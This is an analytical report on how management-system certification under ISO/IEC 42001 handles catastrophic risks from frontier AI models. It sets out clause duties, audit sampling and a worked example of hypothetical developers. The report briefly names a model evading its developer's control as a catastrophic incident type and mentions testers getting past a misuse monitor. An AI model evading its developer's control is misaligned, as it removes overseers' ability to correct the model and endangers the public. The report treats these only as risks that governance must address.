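# Certifying AI catastrophic-risk controls under general management-system standards

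## What does a management-system certificate attest?

In management-system certification, an independent firm called a certification body audits how an organisation runs some part of its work and issues a certificate if the arrangements meet a published standard. The audit may cover product quality, environmental impact, information security or the ability to keep operating through a disruption. Since 2023 it may also cover artificial intelligence (AI), under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing an organisation's AI activities. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which published it, write voluntary standards for industry and leave the auditing to others.

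Some AI developers also work on catastrophic risk, a problem that few holders of such certificates face. This is the risk of mass casualties or comparably extreme damage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Other statutes and company documents define catastrophic risk differently.

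A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will identify, measure and control catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It usually defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to applying stronger safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

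Under ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015), the standard that certification bodies must follow, certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to specified requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has implemented it effectively. Because the organisation sets its own policy and objectives, a developer that sets low objectives and reliably meets them has a fair claim to a certificate. It must still take account of its legal duties and the requirements of interested parties, and an auditor can object if it has ignored them.

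### The common structure

Annex SL, ISO's rules for the committees that draft management-system standards (ISO, 2021), defines a management system as the linked elements an organisation uses to establish policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them. These elements include roles, planning and day-to-day operation. Annex SL also sets identical clause numbers, titles and core text for every management-system standard that contains requirements. *A guide to Annex SL*, by the certification body LRQA, lists ten clauses. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and terms. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and roughly follow the plan-do-check-act cycle long used in quality management.

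| Clause | What the organisation must do | Place in the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Work out which outside and inside issues matter, who has a stake, and where the system's boundaries lie | Plan |
| 5 Leadership | Have top management set a policy and assign responsibilities | Plan |
| 6 Planning | Address risks and opportunities, and set objectives | Plan |
| 7 Support | Provide people, skills, resources and documents | Do |
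| 8 Operation | Run the processes and keep them under control | Do |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit internally, and review the findings at management level | Check |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | Act |

Suppose a developer worries that someone will steal its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. It decides that only named staff may copy them (plan) and sets up access controls and training (do). Every quarter, a manager compares the access list with the staff list (check). One quarter, the manager finds that a former contractor can still log in. The developer closes the account and changes its leaving procedure to prevent a recurrence (act). The cycle isn't specific to AI, so the same structure can be used for food safety and information security.

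Each committee supplements the shared core with text on its own subject. Annex SL permits new paragraphs, new definitions and extra requirements, as long as they do not contradict or undermine the harmonised text. That text changes from time to time, and DIN Media's *Harmonized structure for management system standards with guidance for use* (2024) is a more recent edition than the 2021 directives.

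Under Annex SL, a management-system standard must not include product or service specifications, and ISO also excludes "test methods, performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)" for what the organisation provides. A drafting committee can therefore require a developer to decide how it will test a model for dangerous abilities, record the results and act on them, but it cannot specify in the same standard which test to run or which score should stop a release. ISO may publish such tests and limits elsewhere. A developer may also set its own limits, and an auditor can then check whether the developer keeps to them.

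### Requirements and guidance

ISO classifies management-system standards that contain requirements as Type A and those that contain guidelines as Type B. It writes requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". To record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to fulfil a requirement, an auditor has to cite a "shall" statement.

ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to managing risk, contains no requirements to certify against. It recommends principles, a framework for embedding risk management in an organisation, and a process for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. ISO did not intend it for certification. A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may also follow ISO 31000 in its risk assessments, but the certificate is based only on the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001.

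Auditors work from a similar pair of documents. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements that certification bodies must meet, while ISO 19011 gives advice on method to anyone who audits a management system. The newest edition of ISO 19011 adds guidance for remote and hybrid audits, according to iTeh Standards' *May 2026 Brings New Standards for Quality Management, Auditing, and Tourism Services* (2026).

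### One certificate, from scope to renewal

An AI developer might have one department that sells a customer-service assistant and a research division that trains large general-purpose models. Before the audit, the developer proposes a scope, which is the set of activities, products, sites and roles that the certificate will cover. It has considerable freedom in doing so, because an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 can be a single department of a larger company, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. If the developer proposes only the customer-service department, the certificate will carry the company's name but have no bearing on the research division, where most of the catastrophic risk presumably lies. The certificate has to state its scope, so a careful reader can discover this from the certificate, but not from a logo on a website alone.

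The developer and the certification body then sign a legally enforceable agreement covering every site within the scope. The certification body works out how much time the audit needs, taking into account size, complexity and the maturity of the system. In a set of questions and answers published by European Accreditation (2018), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, one questioner observed that certification bodies tend to allow time for writing the report but leave preparation to the auditors' personal time. The association replied that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to determine the time needed to plan and carry out a complete and effective audit.

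The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the policy, the proposed scope, the risk assessments and the plans for internal audit and management review to judge whether the developer is ready, and they warn of anything likely to fail later. In stage 2 they interview staff, watch work in progress and pull records to check whether people do what the documents prescribe. For the weight-theft control, an auditor might ask for last year's four quarterly reviews and a selection of access approvals, and trace each approval back to a person entitled to give it.

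If the auditor finds one review three weeks late, that is probably a minor nonconformity, which ISO defines as one that does not affect the system's capability to achieve its intended results. If nobody has carried out a review since the previous winter and several former employees can still copy the weights, the auditor has reason to grade the finding as major, because there is significant doubt that effective process control is in place. Several minor findings about the same requirement can also amount to a major one if together they show a systemic failure.

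For each finding, the developer must make a correction, which removes the fault, and take a corrective action, which removes its cause. For example, closing the stale accounts is a correction, while making the personnel office notify the security team of every departure is a corrective action. Before it grants the certificate, the certification body must verify that the developer has dealt with any major nonconformity. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, it need only accept the developer's plan, so a developer can be certified while known minor faults remain unrepaired. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision.

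A certificate normally runs for three years. Surveillance audits must take place at least once every calendar year, except in the year of recertification, and the first must come no more than 12 months after the certification decision, according to training slides from IAS (2021), a US accreditation body. If our developer obtains its certificate on 1 July 2026, the auditors must return by 1 July 2027 and again during 2028, and the certification body must complete a recertification audit before the certificate expires in mid-2029. European Accreditation advised in 2019 that if an unforeseen event pushes a visit into the next January, the certification body should treat the case as exceptional, document its reasons and consider measures such as suspending the certificate in the meantime.

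Surveillance audits are shorter than the initial audit and need not cover the whole system. The auditors check internal audits, management reviews, complaints, progress on earlier findings and any changes, along with a selection of operations. Recertification covers the whole system again. Between visits, the client has to report significant changes, and the certification body can order a special audit at short notice or suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate. Even so, annual visits are infrequent for an industry in which a developer may release several models between audits.

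First certificates also vary in how much operating history they are based on. According to AIQI Consortium's answers, a newly formed organisation may seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001 before its business is fully operational, if it can show that procedures, policies and governance structures exist and fit the standard. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that certification demonstrates effective implementation, because a firm that has barely begun work can show an auditor its plans but will have few records of having followed them.

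### What a sample can reveal

Auditors cannot read everything. ISO acknowledges in a note that any audit relies on sampling and "is not a guarantee of 100 % conformity with requirements". Suppose that 5% of a developer's access approvals are defective, say because the approver had no authority, and that an auditor draws 20 at random from a large file. Each approval drawn has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that the sample contains no defective approvals is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

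For a defect rate d and a sample of n records, the chance of seeing no defect is (1 − d)^n. The right-hand column below gives the smallest n that brings this chance under 5%.

| Share of records that are defective | Chance that 20 random records show no defect | Records needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

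The same formula shows that a clean sample rules out little. If 14% of records were defective, about one audit in twenty would still find no defects in a sample of 20. A smaller file helps only slightly. If it holds 200 approvals, ten of them defective, a sample of 20 has a 34% chance of missing all ten.

The calculation assumes random draws and an auditor who recognises every defect, but real audits can find more or fewer defects than it predicts. Auditors often select records by judgement. An auditor who has seen many access systems will go straight to the approvals signed during a holiday or in the week before a product launch, and may find in ten records a defect that a random draw of a hundred would miss. Another may take whatever records the guide (the employee the client appoints to assist the audit team) brings out. An outsider cannot compute an error rate for selection by judgement,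 so a certificate cannot carry a statement such as "at most 1% of approvals are defective".

Sampling is good at finding failures that occur throughout an organisation, which may be enough for a manufacturer whose worst case is a batch of returned goods. With model weights, a single bad approval could be catastrophic, and a sample of 20 will nearly always miss it.

### Who checks the certifier, and who pays

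Any firm can audit an organisation and issue a certificate, so accreditation exists to identify the competent firms. An accreditation body assesses the certification body, which in turn assesses the organisation. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), presents this as a chain of trust, with the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) at the top in the United States. ANSI has a stake in this arrangement because it owns ANAB and sells the standard. Certification bodies may work without accreditation, but customers and regulators have less reason to rely on those that do.

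An accreditation body vets certifiers much as certifiers audit their clients. ANSI described the steps when ANAB opened a programme in 2010 for firms that certify disaster readiness. Assessors reviewed the applicant's documented procedures, visited its offices and then watched one of its teams audit a real client. If they had concerns, the applicant had to analyse the cause and supply evidence that it had corrected the problem. A committee of independent volunteers decided whether to grant accreditation, which lasted four years, with surveillance throughout.

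Accreditation bodies in turn assess one another under international agreements, so that a certificate issued in one country carries weight in others. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran these agreements for the accreditation of certification bodies, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran them for laboratories. On 1 January 2026 a single body took over from both and launched its own recognition arrangement, as announced in IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026).

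The rules for certification bodies have changed less. ANSI still treats the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 as current, and Singapore confirmed the text without changes in 2024 (Singapore Standards eShop, *SS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015(2024)*, 2015). A supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, now adds rules for firms that certify AI management systems. The quality standard ISO 9001, the best-known member of the family, is under revision. In August 2025, the certification body DNV expected the new edition in October or November 2026 (DNV, *The draft ISO 9001:2026 has been released*, 2025).

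The organisation under audit pays the certification body. ANSI describes a third-party auditor as having no stake in the outcome, but ISO acknowledges in ISO/IEC 17021-1 that a certification body's revenue comes from its clients and that this is a potential threat to impartiality. Other threats it lists are auditors reviewing their own work, growing too familiar with a client, or feeling intimidated, for instance by the prospect of being replaced. The remedy is largely procedural. A certification body must identify such threats, document how it removes or reduces them, and refuse work when a relationship poses an unacceptable threat, such as when its own subsidiary asks for a certificate. The standard leaves the payment arrangement in place. Researchers have tested in other industries whether payment by the client softens auditors' findings.

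The ban on consultancy has more practical effect. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board for certification bodies uses to assess applicants, reproduces the AI-specific version of the ban from ISO/IEC 42006. A certification body may offer generic, publicly available information and may find out before the audit whether a client is ready, but it may not give company-specific advice as a consultancy service. An auditor can therefore explain what a clause on risk assessment means, but cannot help a developer write its release procedure and then certify the result.

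The certification body must disclose publicly whether it has granted, suspended or withdrawn a certificate, or changed its scope. In return for privileged access, it must keep the client's confidential information private. In practice, the public usually sees the certificate, while only the client and the certification body see the audit report and the nonconformities it lists.

### Systems, products, tests and claims

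Accreditation bodies accredit several kinds of organizations that are easy to confuse. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists laboratories, certification bodies, inspection bodies, and validation and verification bodies separately. Each answers a different question about the same developer.

A certification body that audits the management system asks whether the developer has a sound way of making decisions, acting on them and correcting its mistakes. In product certification, the certifier compares a particular product, perhaps one version of a model, with requirements for products of that kind, and the client has to keep meeting them. For example, a checklist from IECEx, the international certification scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, calls for an agreement under which the client always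 fulfils the certification requirements. Some certification bodies do both kinds of work, but one kind of certificate can't replace the other. A factory with an excellent quality system can still make a lamp that is unfit for a coal mine if nobody specified that it had to be suitable for use there.

A testing laboratory reports measurements. It might report that a model answered 12 of 100 questions about handling a dangerous pathogen at the level of a trained virologist. The result describes that model under those conditions, and someone else has to decide whether 12 is too many. A verifier gathers evidence on whether a developer's claim about the past is true, for example that it ran its full set of biological tests on every model before release last year. A validator assesses claims about the future, such as a forecast that a new filter will block nearly all requests of a certain type,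 by judging whether the assumptions and methods behind them are reasonable.

An auditor of a management system will often ask for test reports, and can call on technical experts to help assess them, as AIQI Consortium notes. If the developer's procedure requires a biological test before every release, the auditor can pick three releases, ask for their reports and check whether managers acted on them. A missing report is a nonconformity. If all three are in order, the auditor normally won't rerun the tests, and the developer still judges whether 100 questions are enough to reveal a dangerous ability.

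## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require for catastrophic risk?

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services that include AI, from a hospital using a purchased scheduling tool to a developer of general-purpose models. The first edition was published in December 2023, and national bodies are still adopting it. Slovenia's SIST (2026) lists it as a national standard dated 2026. India adopted it earlier without changes, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) contains the full text of the clauses and annexes.

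The clauses and annexes of ISO/IEC 42001 don't mention weapons or catastrophic harm, so catastrophic risk falls under duties written for AI risks of every kind. The only worldwide problem the clauses name is climate change, and they require the organisation only to determine whether it is relevant. ISO/IEC (2023) explain in the introduction that the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes and that organisations can draw on other frameworks and their own experience.

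### Two developers with the same finding

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have an AI management system that covers all their work on models. Each tests a new model it has trained and finds that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

Suppose they also agree on the numbers, which are invented and far more precise than any real developer could estimate. Released without special safeguards, the model would create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. A usage policy that forbids such work, backed by monitoring of conversations, would stop four in five attempts, cutting the yearly chance to 1 in 50,000 and expected deaths to 0.2 a year.

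Alder withholds the model. Birch releases it with the usage policy and monitoring, and accepts the residual risk (the risk that remains after controls). Both then apply for certification.

### Context, scope and policy

Clause 4 requires each developer to determine the external and internal issues that affect its AI management system, consider the intended purpose of its models, and define its role, such as producer or provider. The developer must also determine which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address. An interested party is anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it. An auditor could therefore ask Birch why its list includes customers and investors but no public-health authority. Birch would need to answer, but it would still choose which requirements to address.

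The developer must consider the same issues when it sets the scope. If Birch had left its pre-release testing team out of scope, an auditor could ask how the exclusion fits with a context analysis that mentions misuse.

Under clause 5, top management must set an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and provides a framework for objectives. The policy must also commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving the management system, but it need not include a commitment to safety. Guidance in Annex B recommends that the policy reflect how much risk the organisation is willing to pursue or retain. Alder could satisfy the clause with a policy that rules out any model that could contribute to mass casualties, and Birch could satisfy it with one that favours wide access with proportionate safeguards.

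If Birch's policy promised never to release such a model, the auditor could hold Birch to that promise. But Annex B recommends that a policy include a process for deviations and exceptions, and a properly recorded exception might allow the release.

### Risk criteria and risk assessment

Clause 6.1.1 requires an organisation to set AI risk criteria that help it distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. The clause does not specify a numerical threshold, give a method for choosing one or list harms that are always unacceptable.

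Alder decides that any event that could kill more than 50 people must have a yearly chance below 1 in a million. Birch decides that expected deaths from any one model must stay below 0.5 a year.

| | No special safeguards | Usage policy and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 0.2 |
| Alder's criterion (chance below 1 in 1,000,000) | Fails | Fails, by a factor of 20 |
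| Birch's criterion (fewer than 0.5 expected deaths) | Fails | Passes |

The two criteria lead to opposite decisions from the same estimate, yet both satisfy clause 6.1.1. Alder's is stricter about rare disasters because it doesn't count a low average toll in a risk's favor. An auditor may prefer Alder's criterion but has no clause to cite against Birch's.

Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to design its risk assessment process so that repeated assessments can produce consistent, valid and comparable results. The organisation must analyse the potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, "where applicable", the realistic likelihood of each risk. It must then compare the results with its risk criteria.

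This gives an auditor more to check. Birch's case depends on stopping four attempts in five, so the auditor can ask where that figure comes from. If Birch took it from a supplier's brochure while its own testers got past the monitor half the time, the result is hardly valid. If half the attempts get through, the expected toll is 0.5 deaths a year and the model fails Birch's criterion. It would also fail if the original estimate of 1 in 10,000 were ten times too low, since the toll with safeguards would then be two deaths a year. The auditor can also check when Birch wrote its criterion. If Birch wrote it the week after the test results came in, it will struggle to show that its process would treat another model the same way.

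Clause 6.1.2 also doesn't prescribe a baseline for measuring risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that established risk-management standards usually base acceptance criteria on explicit methods for setting tolerable risk, whereas frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. It also finds that developers widely and inconsistently use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and that their baselines differ. Birch could count only the harm beyond what a novice could already cause with a search engine, or with a rival's model, and report a much smaller figure.

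The standard also lacks a common scale for risk. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) point out that ISO/IEC 42001 has no technical taxonomy of AI failures and no scoreable measure of system-level risk. They propose their own scoring method based on more than 1,200 recorded incidents, but those records offer little help with a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

The risk assessment may also have a gap at its starting point, though the impact assessment largely closes it. Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. A developer whose only objectives concern accuracy and uptime could argue that biological misuse threatens neither. Annex C suggests safety as an objective, but the annex is not binding, and each organisation determines which objectives are relevant to it.

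### Impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to have a process for assessing how developing, providing or using AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment.

This clause is probably the hardest for Birch to evade, because Birch's own tests have shown what a novice could do with the model, so it cannot call the misuse unforeseeable. Annex B also recommends analysing how actors can misuse AI systems, and it mentions uses in which malfunctions can cause death or injury.

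The clause also applies to Alder's withheld model, because it covers the consequences of development as well as use. Someone could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model internally. If Alder records only "not released, no impact", an auditor can object.

Schellman, a certification body, describes the impact assessment as separate from the risk assessment and focused on outsiders, and says the standard is less prescriptive about how to conduct it. The company in its example, which uses OpenAI's speech-to-text service, had flagged concerns such as political bias and copyright infringement. The same clause covers these concerns and catastrophic ones such as biological weapons.

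Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes the assessment as required where systems pose high potential impact. Clause 6.1.4 has no such limit, although under Annex B an organisation's procedures should set out when an assessment is needed. Birch's model would qualify on either reading, but the difference could matter for a developer that has classed its model as low-impact without testing it.

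### Risk treatment and the Statement of Applicability

After a developer has assessed its risks, clause 6.1.3 requires it to select treatment options and determine all the controls needed to carry them out. The developer must then compare these controls with the list in Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any necessary ones, and add its own where the annex lacks a control it needs.

The developer then produces a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted or excluded and why. According to a note to its definition in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the statement must reflect all identified risks and the controls for them. Finally, the developer draws up a treatment plan, and "designated management" must approve the plan and the acceptance of the residual risks.

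Birch's statement would list the usage policy and monitoring as controls for biological misuse. The auditor could object if the statement omitted that risk, if it gave no reason for an exclusion, or if the manager had signed after the release. Alder's statement would list access restrictions and protection of the weights, with a signature accepting any remaining risk of theft.

Birch chooses which manager accepts a risk. The standard requires internal audits to be impartial, but it doesn't require the same of this manager. Birch could choose the head of the product team, whose bonus depends on the launch. An auditor might record this as an opportunity for improvement, but would find it hard to write up as a nonconformity.

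### The 38 controls of Annex A

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10. An organisation need not use every control and may design its own. It can exclude a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no external rule requires it. However, some controls repeat a duty in clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation that excludes one of them must still meet that duty.

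| Group | Controls | Duty also found in the clauses? |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | AI policy; alignment with other policies; policy review | Policy yes (5.2); the other two in part |
| A.3 Internal organisation | Roles and responsibilities; a process for reporting concerns | Roles yes (5.3); reporting concerns no |
| A.4 Resources | Records of resources in general, data, tools, computing and people | People in part (7.2); the others no |
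| A.5 Impact assessment | Process; documentation; effects on individuals and groups; effects on societies | Yes, for the most part (6.1.4 and 8.4) |
| A.6 Life cycle | Development objectives; development processes; system requirements; design records; verification and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; technical documentation; event logs | Objectives, processes and monitoring in part (6.2, 8.1 and 9.1); the other six no |
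| A.7 Data | Data management; acquisition; quality; provenance; preparation | No |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | User information; outside reports of adverse impacts; incident communication; reporting obligations | In part (7.4) |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | Processes for responsible use; objectives; use as intended | Objectives in part (6.2); the other two no |
| A.10 Third parties | Division of responsibilities; suppliers; customers | Suppliers in part (8.1); the other two no |

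The controls on testing and release, which matter most in this case, have no direct equivalent in the clauses. Under A.6.2.4 a developer must define how it will verify and validate a system, and under A.6.2.5 it must ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". Birch could in theory exclude both controls, but it would have to explain why a company that found a route to a biological weapon during testing needs no testing or release requirements, and no competent auditor should accept that.

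Control A.6.2.5 is the closest the standard comes to a release gate. The developer decides which requirements a model must meet before release. Annex B suggests requirements such as passing tests, meeting performance metrics and obtaining sign-offs. If Birch had made a low score on a biological test one of its release criteria and then released the model despite a high score, the auditor could cite the control.

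If the model misses the criteria, Annex B recommends that the organisation "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", so it can manage them and still go ahead. Annex B is normative, meaning it is part of the standard proper, but it consists of recommendations. An organisation's Statement of Applicability doesn't have to justify ignoring any of them.

Control A.3.3, one of the less technical controls, could matter a good deal. It requires the organisation to have a process for reporting concerns about its role with an AI system. Annex B recommends options for anonymity, staff with power to investigate, and protection from reprisals. A Birch biologist who thought the monitoring estimate was too optimistic would at least have a way to report it. A developer would need a reason to exclude this control, and it is hard to think of a good one for a company that handles catastrophic risk.

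### Operation, review and correction

Clauses 7 to 10 apply to whatever the developer has decided. Clause 7 requires the developer to provide resources, ensure that people whose work affects AI performance are competent, and keep records of that competence. An auditor could ask Birch for the qualifications of whoever designed its biological test.

Under clause 8, the developer must implement its controls and monitor their effectiveness. It must also repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. Enabling the model to order laboratory supplies would be a significant change. A rival's release of a similar model would arguably be one too, because it might change Alder's view of what withholding achieves.

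Suppose Birch learns three months after release that its monitor stops only half the attempts. Clause 8.3 requires it to review the failed treatment, repeat the process in clause 6.1.3 and update the plan. Birch might add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. It might also revise its criterion or ask the designated manager to accept the higher risk. No clause sets a deadline or requires Birch to take the model offline while it decides.

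Clause 10.2 gives an auditor the strongest basis for wanting the model offline. When a nonconformity occurs, the organisation must, as applicable, act to control and correct it and deal with the consequences, and its corrective actions must be appropriate to the effects. If the effects could include thousands of deaths, leaving the model available for a quarter looks inappropriate. Birch could reply that it followed its procedure throughout, so a control performing worse than expected isn't a nonconformity. Competent auditors might well disagree about whether it is.

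The company then runs two internal checks. Under clause 9.2, internal auditors must test whether the management system meets both the standard and the organisation's own requirements. Under clause 9.3, top management must review the system at planned intervals. The review must cover trends in nonconformities, monitoring results and audit results, as well as changes in external issues. The list does not include accepted residual risks. If Birch's designated manager sits below top management, its chief executive could complete every required review without revisiting the decision to release.

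### Guidance for developers and rules for auditors

Three companion standards surround ISO/IEC 42001. Two help the developer, and the third binds the certification body.

ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, is guidance on managing AI risk. Notes in ISO/IEC 42001 refer to it for deciding how much risk to take, carrying out risk management, and describing objectives and sources of risk. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, the identical European edition, is for organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, and each can adapt it to its own context. Alder and Birch could both follow it and keep their different criteria.

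ISO/IEC 42005 gives similar help with impact assessment. It covers how and when to perform an assessment, at which stages of a system's life, and how to document it (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its published contents list includes a section on establishing thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses (ISO/IEC, 2025). Birch could use that section to classify work on dangerous pathogens as a restricted use. This would make its assessment more orderly, but Birch would still set the threshold itself.

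Both documents are guidance, so an auditor cannot raise a nonconformity against a developer for ignoring them. That changes if the developer writes one of them into its own procedures, because its internal audits must cover the developer's own requirements.

ISO/IEC 42006, the supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, was published in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. Until then, certification bodies had no published international rules on what an auditor of AI management systems should know. According to the scope statement from ISO/IEC (2025), the supplement is meant to support competence, consistency and reliability in the certification of these systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes the certification market as new and says that certifiers' personnel need specific competence criteria.

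A certifier auditing Birch must therefore be able to show competence in AI management systems, which does not require expertise in virology. An auditor who understands machine learning well may notice that a test used too few prompts, but would probably need a biologist as a technical expert to judge whether the questions cover the steps where novices usually fail.

Even a well-staffed team would have no agreed standard for judging AI evaluations. In its answers on ISO/IEC 42001, AIQI Consortium says that standards for evaluating AI in particular domains, such as language, are still being prepared, and that it knows of no widely adopted standard that fully covers how a model's performance changes after retraining. An auditor who thinks Birch's biological test is poor must argue largely from general scientific practice and the word "valid" in clause 6.1.2.

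### Could an auditor refuse Birch?

Birch can choose its own criteria, but the standard still limits its freedom. Birch must assess foreseeable misuse, including the consequences for people who are not its customers. It must carry the result into the risk assessment, show the risk in its Statement of Applicability and have a designated manager accept the remaining risk. It must then verify that the safeguards work. A developer that found the hazard and kept it out of the file would fail several of these requirements, as would one that recorded the hazard and did nothing more.

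The defender can also question the criteria themselves. Suppose Birch had adopted a rule that any risk was acceptable if it did not reduce revenue. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria that support the assessment of AI risk impacts, and clause 6.1.2 requires an analysis of consequences for societies. A criterion that did not count deaths outside the company would make that analysis pointless, and an auditor could reasonably reject it.

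Law can also set the limit on acceptable risk that the standard lacks. Clause 5.2 requires the AI policy to commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements, so if a statute banned the release of such a model, Birch would have a problem under the standard as well as in court. Dhiman similarly concludes that the standard governs the organisation's processes and leaves context, contract or law to define unacceptable risk. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an overview by Estonia's standards body, EVS, also presents the standard as a framework that helps organisations comply with laws but does not replace them.

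These arguments are sound, and the standard does make risks harder to neglect or conceal. But Birch did neither. It assessed the misuse, counted deaths outside the company, recorded its reasoning, obtained a signature and monitors the outcome. If its estimates are honest and no law forbids the release, an auditor has no grounds to refuse the certificate. Alder also conforms if it has dealt with theft and internal misuse. The standard requires each company to have an acceptable level of risk but does not set that level.

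### Weak tests and the missing duty to stop

The quality of testing may be a bigger weakness than the freedom to choose criteria. An organisation has to document and treat the risks it has identified, and it will identify few if its tests are poor.

A third developer, Cedar, has a model that gives dangerous biological help in 2% of attempts. If Cedar makes 20 independent attempts to elicit this help, the chance that it finds nothing is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With 200 attempts, that chance drops to about 2%. If Cedar stops at 20 and finds nothing, its Statement of Applicability need not mention a weapons capability, and no manager has to accept the risk. Cedar's file will look tidier than Birch's, although Cedar knows less about its model than Birch does about its own.

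An auditor can challenge Cedar because twenty attempts are too few to rule out a rare failure, and clause 6.1.2 requires a process that can give valid results. But the auditor has to notice the problem, and Cedar's file gives less reason to look for it. A developer that tests thoroughly also creates more work for itself at the next audit, which gives it a reason to test less, even though the standard is meant to encourage care.

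No clause requires an organisation to withhold or withdraw a model because the risk is too high. The organisation must use its own criteria to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but clause 6.1.2 only requires it to compare each risk with those criteria and set priorities for treatment. Clause 6.1.3 then requires a manager to approve accepting the residual risk, but does not require that risk to meet the criteria. On the wording alone, Birch's manager could accept an expected two deaths a year when the limit is 0.5.

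Most auditors would question Birch closely about such a decision and ask what purpose its criteria served. They would have a much stronger case if Birch's own procedure barred the release of any model above the limit, because releasing one would then breach a requirement of Birch's management system. But Birch decides whether to write that rule and can later repeal it, and clause 6.3 requires only that it make the change in a planned manner.

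## What do AI developers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover?

Anda Bologa wrote in 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that six large AI companies advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. She notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations. The table shows what the companies have published about their certificates, with undated certificates last.

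| Company | Announced | Certifier and accreditation | Products and models named | Declared role | Where to read the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | November 2024 | Accredited; certifier not named | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract, Transcribe | Not stated | Certificate in AWS Artifact, for customers |
| Google | December 2024 | Accredited; certifier not named | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace, Gemini app | Not stated | Certificate in IAF CertSearch |
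| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman, accredited by ANAB | None in the announcement | Not stated | Certificate in its Trust Center |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | March 2025 | Mastermind, accredited by IAS | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat; later Copilot Studio | Not stated | Certificate and audit report in its Service Trust Portal |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Undated | Mastermind, accredited by IAS | Azure AI Foundry Models, including Azure OpenAI models; Security Copilot | Not stated | Certificate and report in the same portal |
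| IBM | Undated | Schellman, accredited by ANAB | Granite language models | Not stated | No location given |
| OpenAI | Undated | Neither named | Consumer and business AI products and models | Producer and provider | No location given |

The four dated certificates all came before ISO/IEC 42006 set competence rules for certifiers in July 2025.

### Services, apps and one family of models

Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* lists the four services that AWS had certified first. Two of them, Textract and Transcribe, turn documents and recordings into text. A third, Bedrock, is more relevant to catastrophic risk because it gives customers access to large models from several developers, but the announcement does not mention how Amazon trains its own models.

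*Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced the certificate without listing the products it covers. A Google Cloud page now lists the company's cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. Neither page mentions Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models. The division's work might fall within the scope, since the app can't run without a model. Alternatively, Google might treat the division as an internal supplier and leave its training runs and safety tests out of the audit. The scope statement on the certificate may settle the question.

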